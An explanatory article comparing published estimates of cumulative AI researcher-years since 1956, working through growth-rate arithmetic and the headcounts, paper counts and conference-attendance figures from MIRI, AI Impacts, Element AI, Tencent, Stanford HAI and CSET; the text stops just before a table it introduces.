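# Published estimates of cumulative AI researcher-years compared

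## What a cumulative total of AI researcher-years measures

Most accounts date the field of artificial intelligence (AI) to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. From the start, one of the field's central aims was to build a machine that could match people at all kinds of intellectual work. Forecasters who estimate when that will happen often start from how long researchers have been trying, which is about seventy years. A cumulative total of researcher-years measures the amount of work done rather than the time elapsed. Since 2014, several authors have gathered data relevant to such a total, but they measured different things, mostly for other purposes, and few of them calculated a total.

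A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher, so ten people who work for five years put in fifty researcher-years. The headcount is the number of people counted as AI researchers in a given year. The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in the headcount or in a proxy for it, such as the number of papers or conference attendance. The cumulative total is all the researcher-years worked from a chosen start date, usually 1956, to a chosen end date.

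Headcount and total relate to each other roughly as speed relates to distance. If 100,000 people work in the field this year, they add 100,000 researcher-years to the total this year, however large or small it was before. (This assumes that everyone in the headcount works on AI for the whole year. A student who co-writes one paper in the spring and then leaves for a bank adds less than a researcher-year, but a count of authors treats that student like anyone else.)

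### Why forecasters wanted effort as well as years

Calendar years are a poor measure of AI research effort because the amount of research done in a year varies so much. A handful of people worked on AI in 1957, and many thousands do now. In a 2014 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Jonah Sinick and a colleague argued that funding, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years (researcher-years weighted by the researcher's productivity) are all more relevant to progress than the date. Forecasting from these inputs requires knowing how much of each it took to bring the field to its current state, which for human effort is a cumulative total of researcher-years.

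Economists who study innovation have another reason not to rely on calendar time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A forecast based only on dates would miss this increase. The finding is also a reason for caution about researcher-years, because each one produces less progress than it used to.

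The choice of unit can change a forecast a good deal. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. AGI here means programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The central estimate was 4% based on calendar years without AGI and 8% based on growth in researcher-years. The second estimate was higher because AI research had been growing faster than research in general.

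A total can also be used for purposes other than forecasting dates. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2025) wanted one to judge whether deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, might be the only workable route to intelligence. Part of the evidence for that view is that clever people have looked for other routes since the 1950s without finding one. The strength of this evidence depends on how much they searched, since seventy years of work by a few dozen people would be far weaker evidence than the same period of work by a large profession.

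A total does not show how the work was spread over time. A million researcher-years could be 100,000 people working for a decade or about 14,000 working for seventy years, and there is no reason to expect both groups to achieve the same amount. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of two teams that do the same work. The second copy of a paper adds almost nothing, so extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks. Davidson acknowledges that the preferred researcher-year measure leaves out the benefit of spreading research over a longer time.

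### The total as headcount divided by growth

If the headcount grows exponentially, a short formula links it to the total. Let r₀ be the headcount at the start, g the continuous growth rate, and t the time in years since the start. The headcount at time t is then

r(t) = r₀e^(gt)

The total R after T years is the area under this curve, that is, the integral of r(t) from 0 to T:

R = (r₀e^(gT) − r₀) / g = (r₁ − r₀) / g

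where r₁ is the final headcount. When the field has grown many times over, r₀ is tiny beside r₁, and the total comes very close to r₁/g.

Davidson also writes total researcher-years as the integral of the headcount, but starts the integral in the indefinite past instead of in 1956. Under exponential growth, the earlier start adds r₀/g to the total. With r₀ = 10 researchers in 1956 and a growth rate of g = 0.10, it adds a negligible 100 researcher-years.

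The total equals the work that the present workforce would do in 1/g years. With 100,000 researchers and g = 0.10, the total is about 1,000,000 researcher-years, or ten years' work by everyone now in the field, even though the field is seventy years old. If growth continues at the same rate, the next million takes only about seven years. After the early years, the total also grows at about the same percentage rate as the headcount, so a model that uses only the total's percentage growth doesn't need its size.

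Published growth rates are usually yearly percentages, which differ slightly from g. A yearly rise of 10% corresponds to g = ln 1.10, or 0.095, and a rise of 20% to 0.182. Dividing by 0.20 instead of 0.182 makes the total about 9% too small, which is minor compared with the other errors in this subject.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady continuous rate g per year, the last ten years account for about 1 − e^(−10g) of the total. The table below gives this share for seventy years of growth, along with the totals for two starting headcounts. The headcounts are round numbers chosen for illustration and don't come from any published estimate.

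| Yearly growth | Continuous rate g | Share of total worked in the last ten years | Total, if the headcount is 100,000 today | Total, if the headcount was 10 in 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 40% | 1.98 million | 6,000 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 62% | 1.05 million | 83,000 |
| 20% | 0.182 | 84% | 0.55 million | 19 million |

At 20% annual growth, the first sixty years of AI research account for only 16% of cumulative researcher-years. Even at 5%, which is slow for a young field, two-fifths of the total is less than ten years old. Any quantity that doubles every ten years accumulates about half its total in the last ten. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI patent and publication output doubles about that often. If the number of researchers had grown at the same rate, about half of all AI research effort would date from the past decade.

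The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the same arithmetic in 1961. As Sinick recounts, Price found that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years and concluded that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. Three doublings take 45 years, roughly a working life, and the formula places seven-eighths of the total in that period. Price also found that measures of higher-quality science doubled about every 20 years, and measures of lower-quality science every 10. If AI has followed the same pattern, weighting researcher-years by quality would give earlier decades a larger share of the total. The last ten years account for about 29% of the total if the doubling time is 20 years, and 50% if it is ten.

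### Working back and projecting forward

An estimator with a headcount and a growth rate can build a total by working back from today's headcount or by projecting forward from the headcount in 1956. The two methods would agree if the data were perfect, but with real data they err in opposite directions, as the last two columns of the table show.

When the estimator works back, faster growth gives a smaller total, because it implies that the field was tiny until recently. Doubling the growth rate cuts the total by a little under half. When the estimator projects forward, faster growth gives a much larger total, and any error in the rate compounds over seventy years. Raising g from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the total by 9% with the first method and raises it by 83% with the second. With either method, an error in the starting headcount changes the total by the same proportion.

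Each method also implies a headcount at the other end of the period, which can be checked for plausibility. Working back from 100,000 researchers today at 5% annual growth gives about 3,300 worldwide in 1956, which is far too many, while 20% growth gives less than one. Projecting forward from ten researchers in 1956 at 5% gives about 300 worldwide today. An estimator who trusts both headcounts can calculate the growth rate between them. Ten researchers in 1956 and 100,000 seventy years later imply growth of about 14% a year and a total of about 760,000 researcher-years. Davidson uses this method for two of the report's growth figures, assuming ten people in 1956, but does not compute a total.

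The field's growth has varied, with "AI winters" of reduced funding and interest and a boom after 2012. If the headcount in the example just given grew at 20% a year for the last ten years and more slowly before that, with both ends unchanged, the total would drop by about 22%, from 760,000 to about 590,000, since the field must have been smaller for most of its history. A mistake about growth in the 1970s hardly affects a total calculated by working back from a recent headcount, because so little of the work dates from then. It matters much more when projecting forward from an early headcount, because it changes the headcount of every later year.

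On these grounds, working back looks like the better method if there is a reliable count of researchers today. But two recent headcounts that Davidson lists, made two years apart, differ about ninefold, and a ninefold error in the headcount would make the total wrong by the same factor. The forward method starts from a group small enough to name, which may be part of its appeal. niplav used this method, starting from the attendance at Dartmouth and applying different growth rates to different periods.

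### The published estimates

Most researchers who collected data on AI research effort did not need a cumulative total. *AI conference attendance* (2019), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, counts people at the large AI conferences, many of whom may not be researchers. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* explains that Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis counted the people who published machine-learning papers to compare effort with progress on standard tests. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the same kind of comparison for several areas of software.

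Studies like the last two use an economic model that relates the research effort in each period to the rate of improvement. Researchers using this model can start wherever their data start, without summing the effort since 1956. Forethought's later *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise uses the number of human researchers in the field as its proxy for research effort.

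| Author | Date | What the author measured | Cumulative total stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinick and a colleague, for MIRI | 2014 | Publications, journals, conferences, society members, prizes and funding, mostly as a share of computer science | No |
| AI Impacts | 2019 | Attendance at large AI conferences and its growth | No |
| Besiroglu | 2020 | Unique authors of papers in areas of machine learning | None in Clancy's account |
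| Davidson | 2021 | Growth rate of AI researcher-years, inferred from papers, attendance and headcounts | No |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Unique authors in four areas of software; for computer chess, the number of tests run on proposed changes | No |
| niplav | 2025 | Simulated headcount for each year from 1956 to 2025, added up | Yes: about 150,000 to 5.4 million, with a mean of 1.7 million |

Only niplav's entry gives a figure in researcher-years since 1956. How well the total can be estimated from the others depends on what they counted. A headcount and a growth rate are enough for a rough figure. A growth rate alone gives the ratio of the total to the current headcount. If the 11% a year in Davidson's central case held throughout, the total would be between nine and ten times the headcount. Getting even a rough total from a count of conference attendees also requires the number of researchers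 per attendee.

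## Papers and conference attendance as stand-ins for research effort

Without a list of AI researchers, the easiest things to count are papers and conference attendance, because publishers and organisers keep records of them. Estimating a headcount from either requires a conversion factor, such as the number of papers per researcher per year. If papers per researcher stay constant, papers and researchers grow at the same rate, so estimating growth doesn't require knowing the factor. In practice these factors have drifted enough to affect a cumulative total.

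### MIRI's survey of the field in 2014

Sinick and Luke Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's 2014 survey as a "quick and dirty" start for later researchers. They took most of their figures from Microsoft Academic Search, a bibliographic database that has since closed, and compared AI with computer science as a whole. Shares are safer than raw counts here, because a database that misses a third of all papers undercounts both fields but still gives the right share if it misses AI papers and other papers equally often.

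The database had one heading for AI and separate headings for three closely related subjects: natural language and speech, machine learning and pattern recognition, and computer vision. The last column of the table adds these to AI.

| Measure | Computer science | AI alone, as a share | AI and related subjects, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 1,360 | 8% | 13% |
| Papers, 2005–2010 | no total given | about 10% | about 20% |
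| "Top" conferences | 3,519 | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 63% | 192% |
| Members of the relevant IEEE society | about 85,000 | 8% | – |
| Turing Awards | 46 | 13% | – |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) funding, 2011 | $636 million | 9% | – |

From this evidence, Sinick and Muehlhauser estimate that AI makes up about 10% of computer science. Some of the inputs are less reliable than they look. For the funding share, they assume that AI received a third of one NSF division's budget because the division ran three programmes. They base the Turing Award share on six awards, although the accompanying list has seven.

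The ratio for organisations, 192%, is the outlier. The count includes each organisation once, whether it has one AI author or five hundred, and a university with a computer science department is quite likely to have at least one. The 192% also adds up the figures for four headings, and the same university can appear under each. Sinick and Muehlhauser call the high ratio a puzzle, suggest that the database may count organisations less consistently than papers, and give the figure little weight. Google Scholar searches for the names of the two fields also gave a high ratio, about 30% for recent years, but many papers mention artificial intelligence without being AI research.

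If AI is a tenth of computer science, the US would have about 2,700 AI researchers, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers quoted in the survey. Microsoft Academic Search listed 260,000 AI authors, roughly a hundred times as many. Much of the gap comes from comparing one country's workforce at one time with authors from all countries and many years, and neither figure is a worldwide headcount.

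The author figure could also give a cumulative total, which equals the number of people who have ever worked in the field times the average number of years they worked. At two years each, 260,000 authors make 520,000 researcher-years, and at six years each they make 1.56 million. The survey doesn't give the average, but there is some reason to think it is low. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) found that 5.3 million people published computer science papers between 1990 and 2025, but only 3.7 million of them published two or more. The other 30% may include some people whom the database lists twice, but many of them must be students who published once and left.

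### Quality-adjusted researcher-years

The 10% figure measures quantity, but Sinick and Muehlhauser wanted quality-adjusted researcher-years. Their only evidence on quality was prizes. AI's share of computer science's main prizes roughly matched its share of papers, so they inferred that AI research may be similar in quality to the rest of computer science. This evidence is thin. Apart from the Turing Awards, it consists of one Nevanlinna Prize out of eight, awarded in 1986. It also compares AI with the rest of computer science, whereas a quality-adjusted total since 1956 would require comparing AI researchers across decades.

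The survey's notes list reasons for caution about weighting papers by citations, including pressure from journal editors on authors to cite the editor's own journal. One finance journal's impact factor (a measure of citations per paper) fell from 2.731 to 0.748 without the journal's citations to itself. Sinick and Muehlhauser also mention theory imported from other fields, such as methods from statistics, as an input to AI progress, but no count of AI researchers includes the statisticians.

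### Growth rates from paper counts

Sinick and Muehlhauser wrote that they had not studied the growth in AI researchers in enough depth to make meaningful estimates. As a "very weak proxy", they offered the growth in researchers of all kinds in OECD countries, about 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2005. In their data, the number of AI papers at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. These are yearly rates of at least 15% (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.149) and about 8% (1.5^(1/5) ≈ 1.084).

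More recent counts of AI papers differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives about 258,000 English-language AI papers for 2024. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the large AI conferences, give 21,400 for the same year because they counted only papers at the leading conferences that the website CSRankings covers. The first count is about twelve times the second, so anyone estimating the number of researchers can't use the same number of papers per researcher for both.

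The definition of AI has shifted as well. AI accounts for 40.9% of computer science papers in Stanford HAI's data, compared with MIRI's figure of 10 to 20% a decade earlier. Some of the increase is real, but Stanford HAI uses software that assigns papers to topics by their titles and abstracts, which may well pick up papers that Microsoft Academic Search would have put in another category.

Growth rates should be less sensitive to such choices. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers about 603,000 papers in selected AI journals and conferences. The number of journal papers grew 18-fold over three decades, and the number of conference papers grew 8-fold. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) covers all of computer science, using DBLP, a bibliography of formal publications, and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication.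 The table gives the results as yearly rates.

| Papers | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Microsoft Academic Search | 1965–1995 | at least 15% | Sinick |
| AI, Microsoft Academic Search | 1995–2010 | 8% | Sinick |
| AI, selected journals | about 1990–2021 | 10% | *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* |
| AI, selected conferences | about 1990–2021 | 7% | *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* |
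| AI, all types of publication | 2013–2024 | 9% | Stanford HAI |
| AI, leading conferences | 2015–2024 | roughly 15% | Chen and colleagues |
| All computer science, DBLP | 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 5% | *Behind the Paper Explosion* |
| All computer science, arXiv | 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 21% | *Behind the Paper Explosion* |

Most of the AI growth rates since 1995 are between 7 and 10% a year, with faster growth at the leading conferences. The rate can depend heavily on which database is used. The last two rows cover the same field and years, but one rate is four times the other, presumably because many computer scientists who already published in journals and conferences also began posting on arXiv. If headcount had always grown at the arXiv rate, cumulative researcher-years would be about five times the current headcount, compared with nearly twenty times at the DBLP rate.

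### From papers to people

Suppose that researchers publish P papers in a year, with k authors per paper on average, and that the average author's name appears on m of them. The number of authors is then

H = Pk / m

Ten papers with three authors each list thirty names, so if everyone appears twice, there are fifteen people. The number of authors grows at roughly the growth rate of papers, plus that of authors per paper, minus that of papers per author. Paper counts are therefore a fair proxy for growth in the number of authors only if authors per paper and papers per author stay constant or change at the same rate.

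The number of authors per paper has risen. In AI it doubled from 2.1 to 4.2 between 1990 and 2021, according to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, while single-author papers fell from 31% of the total to 3%. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports a similar rise for computer science, from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. Both increases average a little over 2% a year. Combined with growth at that rate, MIRI's 8% yearly growth in papers between 1995 and 2010 would imply nearly 11% yearly growth in authors if m had not changed.

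m seems to have risen slightly. *Behind the Paper Explosion* counts active authors directly, and on DBLP they increased by about 7% a year while papers increased by 5%. The rise in authors per paper would by itself produce a slightly larger gap. The observed gap almost disappears when the count includes only first authors, as expected if the extra people are mostly co-authors.

It is harder to say whether more co-authors mean more research effort. Sinick and Muehlhauser list the number of co-authors per paper among several signs that the average researcher has become less productive. If so, the extra researcher-years are real but each produces less, and a quality-adjusted total would grow more slowly than the headcount. Some co-authors also do little AI research. For example, a radiologist who co-authors a medical imaging paper by supplying scans may spend the rest of the year treating patients.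 *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* compares journals that attract more multidisciplinary work with journals that attract less, to examine whether such work is a reason for the longer author lists.

Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of *Behind the Paper Explosion*, despite an apparent contradiction, because they divide papers by professors alone, while *Behind the Paper Explosion* divides them by everyone who published. Chen and colleagues found that papers per AI professor doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 a year, counting professors who work in several areas as a fraction in each. The number of professors nearly doubled over the same period, so the number of papers nearly quadrupled. Using papers as the proxy would therefore give a growth rate about twice that of the number of professors. But students write many of these papers, so a professor whose group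 grows from four students to eight can publish twice as much without anyone working faster.

These counts all omit researchers who don't publish, and the share of such researchers may be growing. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while their share of notable new models kept rising. Chance or the slow build-up of citations may explain some of the drop. Still, a drop would be expected if companies were doing more research and publishing less of it, and in that case paper counts understate recent growth in effort.

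### AI Impacts' count of conference attendance

AI Impacts took its attendance data from the 2018 edition of the AI Index. Six of the seven largest AI conferences had 27,396 attendees in 2018, about six times the 4,754 at six smaller conferences. Attendance at the large conferences had grown by a factor of 3.76 since 2011, or 21% a year. (One line of the page gives the period as 2011 to 2019, but that growth comes to 21% a year only over seven years, and AI Impacts published the page in March 2019.) There was no 2018 figure for the seventh large conference, the robotics meeting IROS, but its 2017 attendance of 2,678 was too small to change the result much.

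These are numbers of attendees, and AI Impacts does not convert them to researchers. The choice of conferences also biases the growth rate. AI Impacts picked conferences that had more than 2,000 attendees in 2018 and traced their growth back from there. A conference that was large in 2011 and then shrank would not be on the list, so the method favours conferences that grew. Stanford HAI's later data are consistent with this bias, since attendance at smaller conferences such as UAI, KR and ICAPS stayed about level while attendance at the largest kept growing. Attendance at the leading conferences can therefore rise by 21% a year while the field's workforce grows more slowly.

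AI Impacts' *AI Inputs* lists pages on attendance, funding and the factoring of large numbers, but none on the number of researchers. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) extends MIRI's series for the NSF division that includes AI and finds that funding grew about 9% a year over 21 years. Growth was slower towards the end of that period, at under 4% a year from 2009 to 2016.

AI Impacts puts private investment in AI startups at about $5 billion in 2016, growing by around 50% a year in value and 30% a year in number of deals. Both rates look too low. The number of deals rose from 160 in 2012 to 658 in 2016, which is 42% a year over four years, but AI Impacts seems to have spread the increase over five. These figures are hard to convert into numbers of researchers, since the startups include firms that apply AI to advertising or healthcare, and the investment also pays for computers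 and sales staff.

### Attendance up to 2025

Stanford HAI puts total attendance at major AI conferences at 101,120 in 2025. The largest were the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, with 26,380 attendees, ICLR, with 11,040, and the computer-vision conference CVPR, with 9,380. The twelve conferences in AI Impacts' 2018 data had a total of 32,150 attendees, so comparing the two totals directly gives growth of 18% a year.

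The two totals cover different conferences. Stanford HAI names sixteen, but its total matches the sum of the individual conference figures only if a seventeenth, the language-processing conference ACL, is included. One of the seventeen, ICCV, meets only in odd years, so a 2018 total could not have included it. Without ICCV and IROS, growth since 2018 falls to 15% a year, and the remaining fifteen still include at least three that AI Impacts did not count. So growth at the same conferences was probably slower than 15%, and clearly slower than the earlier 21%. The AI Index's list also changes between editions. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which uses the previous edition, covers thirteen.

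### From attendees to people

A doctoral student who goes to ICLR in the spring, ICML in the summer and NeurIPS in December counts three times. The 101,120 attendances in 2025 could be about 67,000 people who went to an average of 1.5 conferences each, or 34,000 who went to three. This repeat counting affects the growth rate only if the average number of conferences per person changes from year to year. It probably did change, because online attendance made an extra conference much cheaper.

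Online attendance causes the most obvious break in the series. ICML attendance jumped in 2021, which Stanford HAI attributes to the conference being virtual that year. The AI Index adds online, hybrid and in-person participants together, and organisers say online attendance is hard to measure. Attendance growth from 2019 to 2021 therefore overstates growth in the number of researchers, because it includes existing researchers who could now attend without a visa or a plane ticket. Growth measured from 2021 is too low because the starting figure already includes them.

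Many researchers never attend conferences. NeurIPS 2024 had 13,307 attendees and 4,037 papers, according to Chen and colleagues. At 4.2 authors per paper, the average for AI in 2021, those papers would have listed about 17,000 names. Unless many names were repeated, a good number of authors did not attend. Only 3,836 people were first authors, so even if all of them came, they made up less than a third of attendees. The rest were co-authors and people with no paper at the conference. The organisers used a lottery to limit the number of people without papers because demand was approaching the venue's capacity of about 18,000. Once a conference has to turn people away, its attendance depends on the venue's size as well as on interest in the field.

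Stanford HAI puts NeurIPS attendance at 26,380 in 2025, almost twice the 13,307 of the year before. The number of machine-learning researchers is unlikely to have doubled in a year. The organisers added a second site in Mexico City, and the 2025 figure includes online participants, whereas the 2024 figure probably covers only people who attended in Vancouver.

### Author lists from AI Impacts' surveys

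AI Impacts came closer to counting researchers when it recruited people for its surveys about the future of AI. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it randomly divided everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 between its own survey and another group's, then contacted the people in its share whose addresses it could find, about 4,271 in all. If the division was even, the two conferences had at least 8,500 authors that year.

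Survey respondents also estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half the research effort, for instance with 500 researchers instead of 1,000 of the same quality. This in effect halves quality-adjusted researcher-years. The median answer was 25% less progress, compared with 35% less for half the funding and 60% less if computing costs had fallen by a factor of five instead of twenty. These are opinions about a hypothetical past that respondents may have had little reason to consider before. If they are roughly right, progress increases much less than proportionally with effort, and a twofold error in total researcher-years is less serious than it sounds.

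To contact participants for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at five conferences and one journal. It found addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%, which implies a total of about 21,800 authors. This is the closest thing to a researcher count that AI Impacts has published, though it does not present the figure as the size of the field. The count excludes anyone who published nothing that year or only at other venues, such as CVPR or the robotics conferences, and includes students who may have worked on a single paper.

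## Headcounts and who is counted as an AI researcher

A direct headcount doesn't require converting papers or attendance into people, but it needs a rule for who counts as an AI researcher. Davidson lists two headcounts: 22,400 researchers who published in 2019, and 200,000 researchers "in tech" worldwide, from a 2017 study by the Chinese internet company Tencent. The smaller figure is the later one, so growth can't explain the gap. The two sources counted mostly different people, and neither figure covers everyone who did AI research.

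### The 22,400 conference authors

The smaller figure comes from the Global AI Talent Report, a yearly survey by the Montreal software company Element AI. According to VentureBeat (2019), 22,400 people wrote a paper for at least one of 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, so Davidson dates the figure a year too late. That was 19% more than in 2017 and 36% more than in 2015, which implies about 18,800 and 16,500 authors in those years.

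The previous edition of Element AI (2019) surveyed only three conferences and found about 5,000 people publishing and presenting at conferences. The 19% growth figure therefore presumably comes from applying the longer list to both years. Comparing the two editions directly would give growth of about 350% in a year, nearly all of it from the 18 extra conferences.

Element AI produced several other estimates in these years, and they show how much the headcount depends on who is counted as an AI researcher. The table combines the company's 2019 figures with those in IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018).

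| Published | Who counted | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years | fewer than 10,000 |
| 2018 | LinkedIn users with a PhD earned since 2015, AI terms in their profile and coding skills | about 22,000 |
| 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | at most 90,000 |
| 2018 | Publishing and presenting at academic conferences | about 5,000 |
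| 2019 | Specialists who describe themselves as such online | 36,524 |
| 2019 | Authors at 21 leading conferences in 2018 | 22,400 |

Counting PhD holders regardless of when they earned the degree roughly quadruples the 2018 figure. The counts of 22,000 PhD holders and 22,400 conference authors are similar only by coincidence. Element AI's count of self-described specialists rose by 66% in a year, over three times as fast as its count of authors. Some of that rise may come from people who added "deep learning" to their profiles but did the same job as before.

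The author count also has gaps. The 21 conferences were all in English, and the survey missed the work of independent researchers and research that private AI labs and think tanks published elsewhere. It also treated all authors alike, although BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* puts the number whose research had a notable impact at about 4,000, or 18%. For the 2020 edition, Element AI (2020) replaced conferences with arXiv because, it said, limited conference places hid some of the field's growth. It also added engineering and implementation jobs to its estimate of the industry workforce. Each change may have improved that year's estimate, but a growth rate calculated across editions would mostly reflect the changes.

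IndustryWeek points out that Element AI had a commercial reason to make experts look scarce, since companies that can't hire their own are more likely to buy its services. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

### The 200,000 in Tencent's white paper

*2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* ("2017 Global AI Talent White Paper", 2017), by Tencent Research Institute and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, estimates that about 300,000 people worked in AI worldwide, with about 200,000 in industry and 100,000 at 367 universities with AI research programmes. Davidson's figure is the 200,000 in industry, so it leaves out professors and doctoral students.

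Press coverage may have added to the confusion. The technology news site Slashdot reported the total as 300,000 "AI researchers and practitioners", while IndustryWeek gave a range of 200,000 to 300,000, as if the two numbers were low and high estimates of the same group.

The white paper's university figure consists of more than 6,000 academics, more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students, and more than 20,000 people labelled only "others". These are estimates based on the universities listed on CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. Many master's students spend most of their time on courses, so including them makes the figure much broader than a count of researchers.

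The white paper doesn't show the calculation behind its industry figure of 200,000, but its other figures suggest one. It lists 2,617 AI start-ups worldwide in June 2017. The 1,078 in the US had about 78,700 employees and the 592 in China about 39,200, an average of 71 per company across the two countries. If the other 947 start-ups averaged the same size, all 2,617 employed about 185,000 people. The white paper's rough sizes for the AI research teams at Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu, Tencent and Facebook add between 5,000 and 8,500, for a total of between 190,000 and 193,000, close to the published figure.

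The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the 200,000 "researchers" are roughly everyone employed by AI start-ups, including accountants and sales staff, plus a few thousand people in corporate labs. Tencent Research Institute acknowledges that its team finished the work in about two months, used commercial databases that don't cover every company, and filled in missing values by averaging neighbouring entries.

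### Leading conferences and everyone else

Restricting a count to leading conferences leaves out most of the people who publish on AI. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) counts 87,137 papers at 11 major conferences between 2014 and 2023, or just under 9,000 a year. *The state of global AI research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 1.2 million AI articles between 2017 and 2022, or 200,000 a year, even without those published only in Chinese. On these figures, the major conferences publish about one AI article in twenty.

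AI articles had an average of 4.2 authors in 2021, so 200,000 articles would list roughly 840,000 names, counting repeats. Assuming each person appeared on three articles, that would be about 280,000 people a year, more than twelve times Element AI's count of authors. Assuming two articles per person, it would be about 420,000.

Authors are hard to count even at the major conferences. More than 13,000 people had a paper at NeurIPS in 2023, according to Azad and Banu. They removed duplicate names within each conference but not between conferences, so adding up their 11 conference figures would count some people several times. AI Impacts' 2022 list has about 21,800 authors from only six venues, nearly as many as Element AI's 2018 list has from 21 conferences. This suggests that the number of authors at leading venues grew considerably between those years.

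Authors also vary widely in how much they publish. At the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, about 1% of the authors contributed to more than half of the papers, and one person was an author of over 80 papers at the 11 conferences that year. A headcount gives this person the same weight as a student with one paper. This may be more accurate than it seems, because the person still had only one year to work on all 80. Counting papers would credit the same person with far more effort than anyone can put in.

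Acceptance rates affect the count too. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses NeurIPS authors as a proxy for roughly the top fifth of AI research talent. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of the papers submitted in 2022. People whose papers were rejected had also done research, but a count of NeurIPS authors leaves them out unless they had another paper accepted. If the organisers had accepted half of the submissions, the number of "AI researchers" would have jumped without anyone doing more research. IJCAI, a general AI conference, lets each person submit at most eight papers a year. Its author numbers have levelled off while those of other conferences have risen, and Azad and Banu attribute its steady number of papers to the limit.

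Companies can also add researchers without adding authors. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* used LinkedIn data to count people in research jobs with machine-learning skills at five companies. That count rose 27% in the year to June 2020, while the industry's AI publications did not increase.

### CSET's count of the US workforce

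The most detailed recent estimate starts from jobs instead of papers. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates how many people build AI systems in the United States. It defines an AI development job as one that requires specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy models, or who write the software around them. Project managers with no technical skills can also qualify if they contribute directly to development. The definition excludes people who only use AI tools in another job.

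Experts read 1,023 job postings and labelled 230 as AI development. The researchers then wrote more than 60 labelling rules, some based on keywords and others on prompts to a language model, and used them to label 50,000 postings. They trained a classifier on those postings and used it to identify 1.6 million AI development jobs among the 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026.

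The method converts postings to people by assuming that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's workforce as of its job postings. For data scientists, 52% of postings over the whole period were for AI development, so at that share the method would count 52 out of every 100 data scientists. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of the US workforce. CSET's previous method, which counted everyone in certain occupations, gives nearly 28 million for the same labour market, more than fifty times as many.

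The new figure is far more believable than the old one, but less certain than the classifier's test score suggests. In a test on 108 postings, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly accepted seven of the other 63. AI jobs make up a much smaller share of real postings, about three in a thousand. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the rest, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million matches, or 30%, would be false. Most ordinary postings, such as those for nurses or lorry drivers, are easy to reject, so the true error rate may be even lower, but a test on 108 postings can't show whether it is.

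Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their assumption about postings and employment for AI jobs. The assumption would fail if companies were hiring AI developers faster than other staff in the same occupation, because AI jobs would make up a larger share of new postings than of the existing workforce. This seems quite likely in a growing field, and it would make the 519,000 figure too high.

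As an estimate of researchers, the figure is both too broad and too narrow. It may include an engineer who installs an existing model for an insurance company, but it probably leaves out most doctoral students, because universities rarely recruit them through ordinary job postings. It also covers only the US. According to BetaKit, 46% of the people in Element AI's 2019 sample of the AI industry worked for US-based employers. If the same share held in 2026, 519,000 people in the US would imply about 1.1 million worldwide. Element AI's earlier searches leaned towards English-language sources, so the true US share may have been lower and the world total higher.

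### Three people under each definition

Suppose three people in the US each work for two years. A doctoral student publishes one paper at ICML and one at NeurIPS each year. A data engineer at a large AI lab prepares training data and publishes nothing. A professor publishes one paper at a leading conference every two years and spends half the working week on research and half on teaching.

The student, the engineer and the professor put in five researcher-years if preparing data counts as research, and three if it doesn't. The five are two each from the student and the engineer and one from the professor. The table shows the total each headcount would give if it were taken in both years and each person counted as one researcher-year each time.

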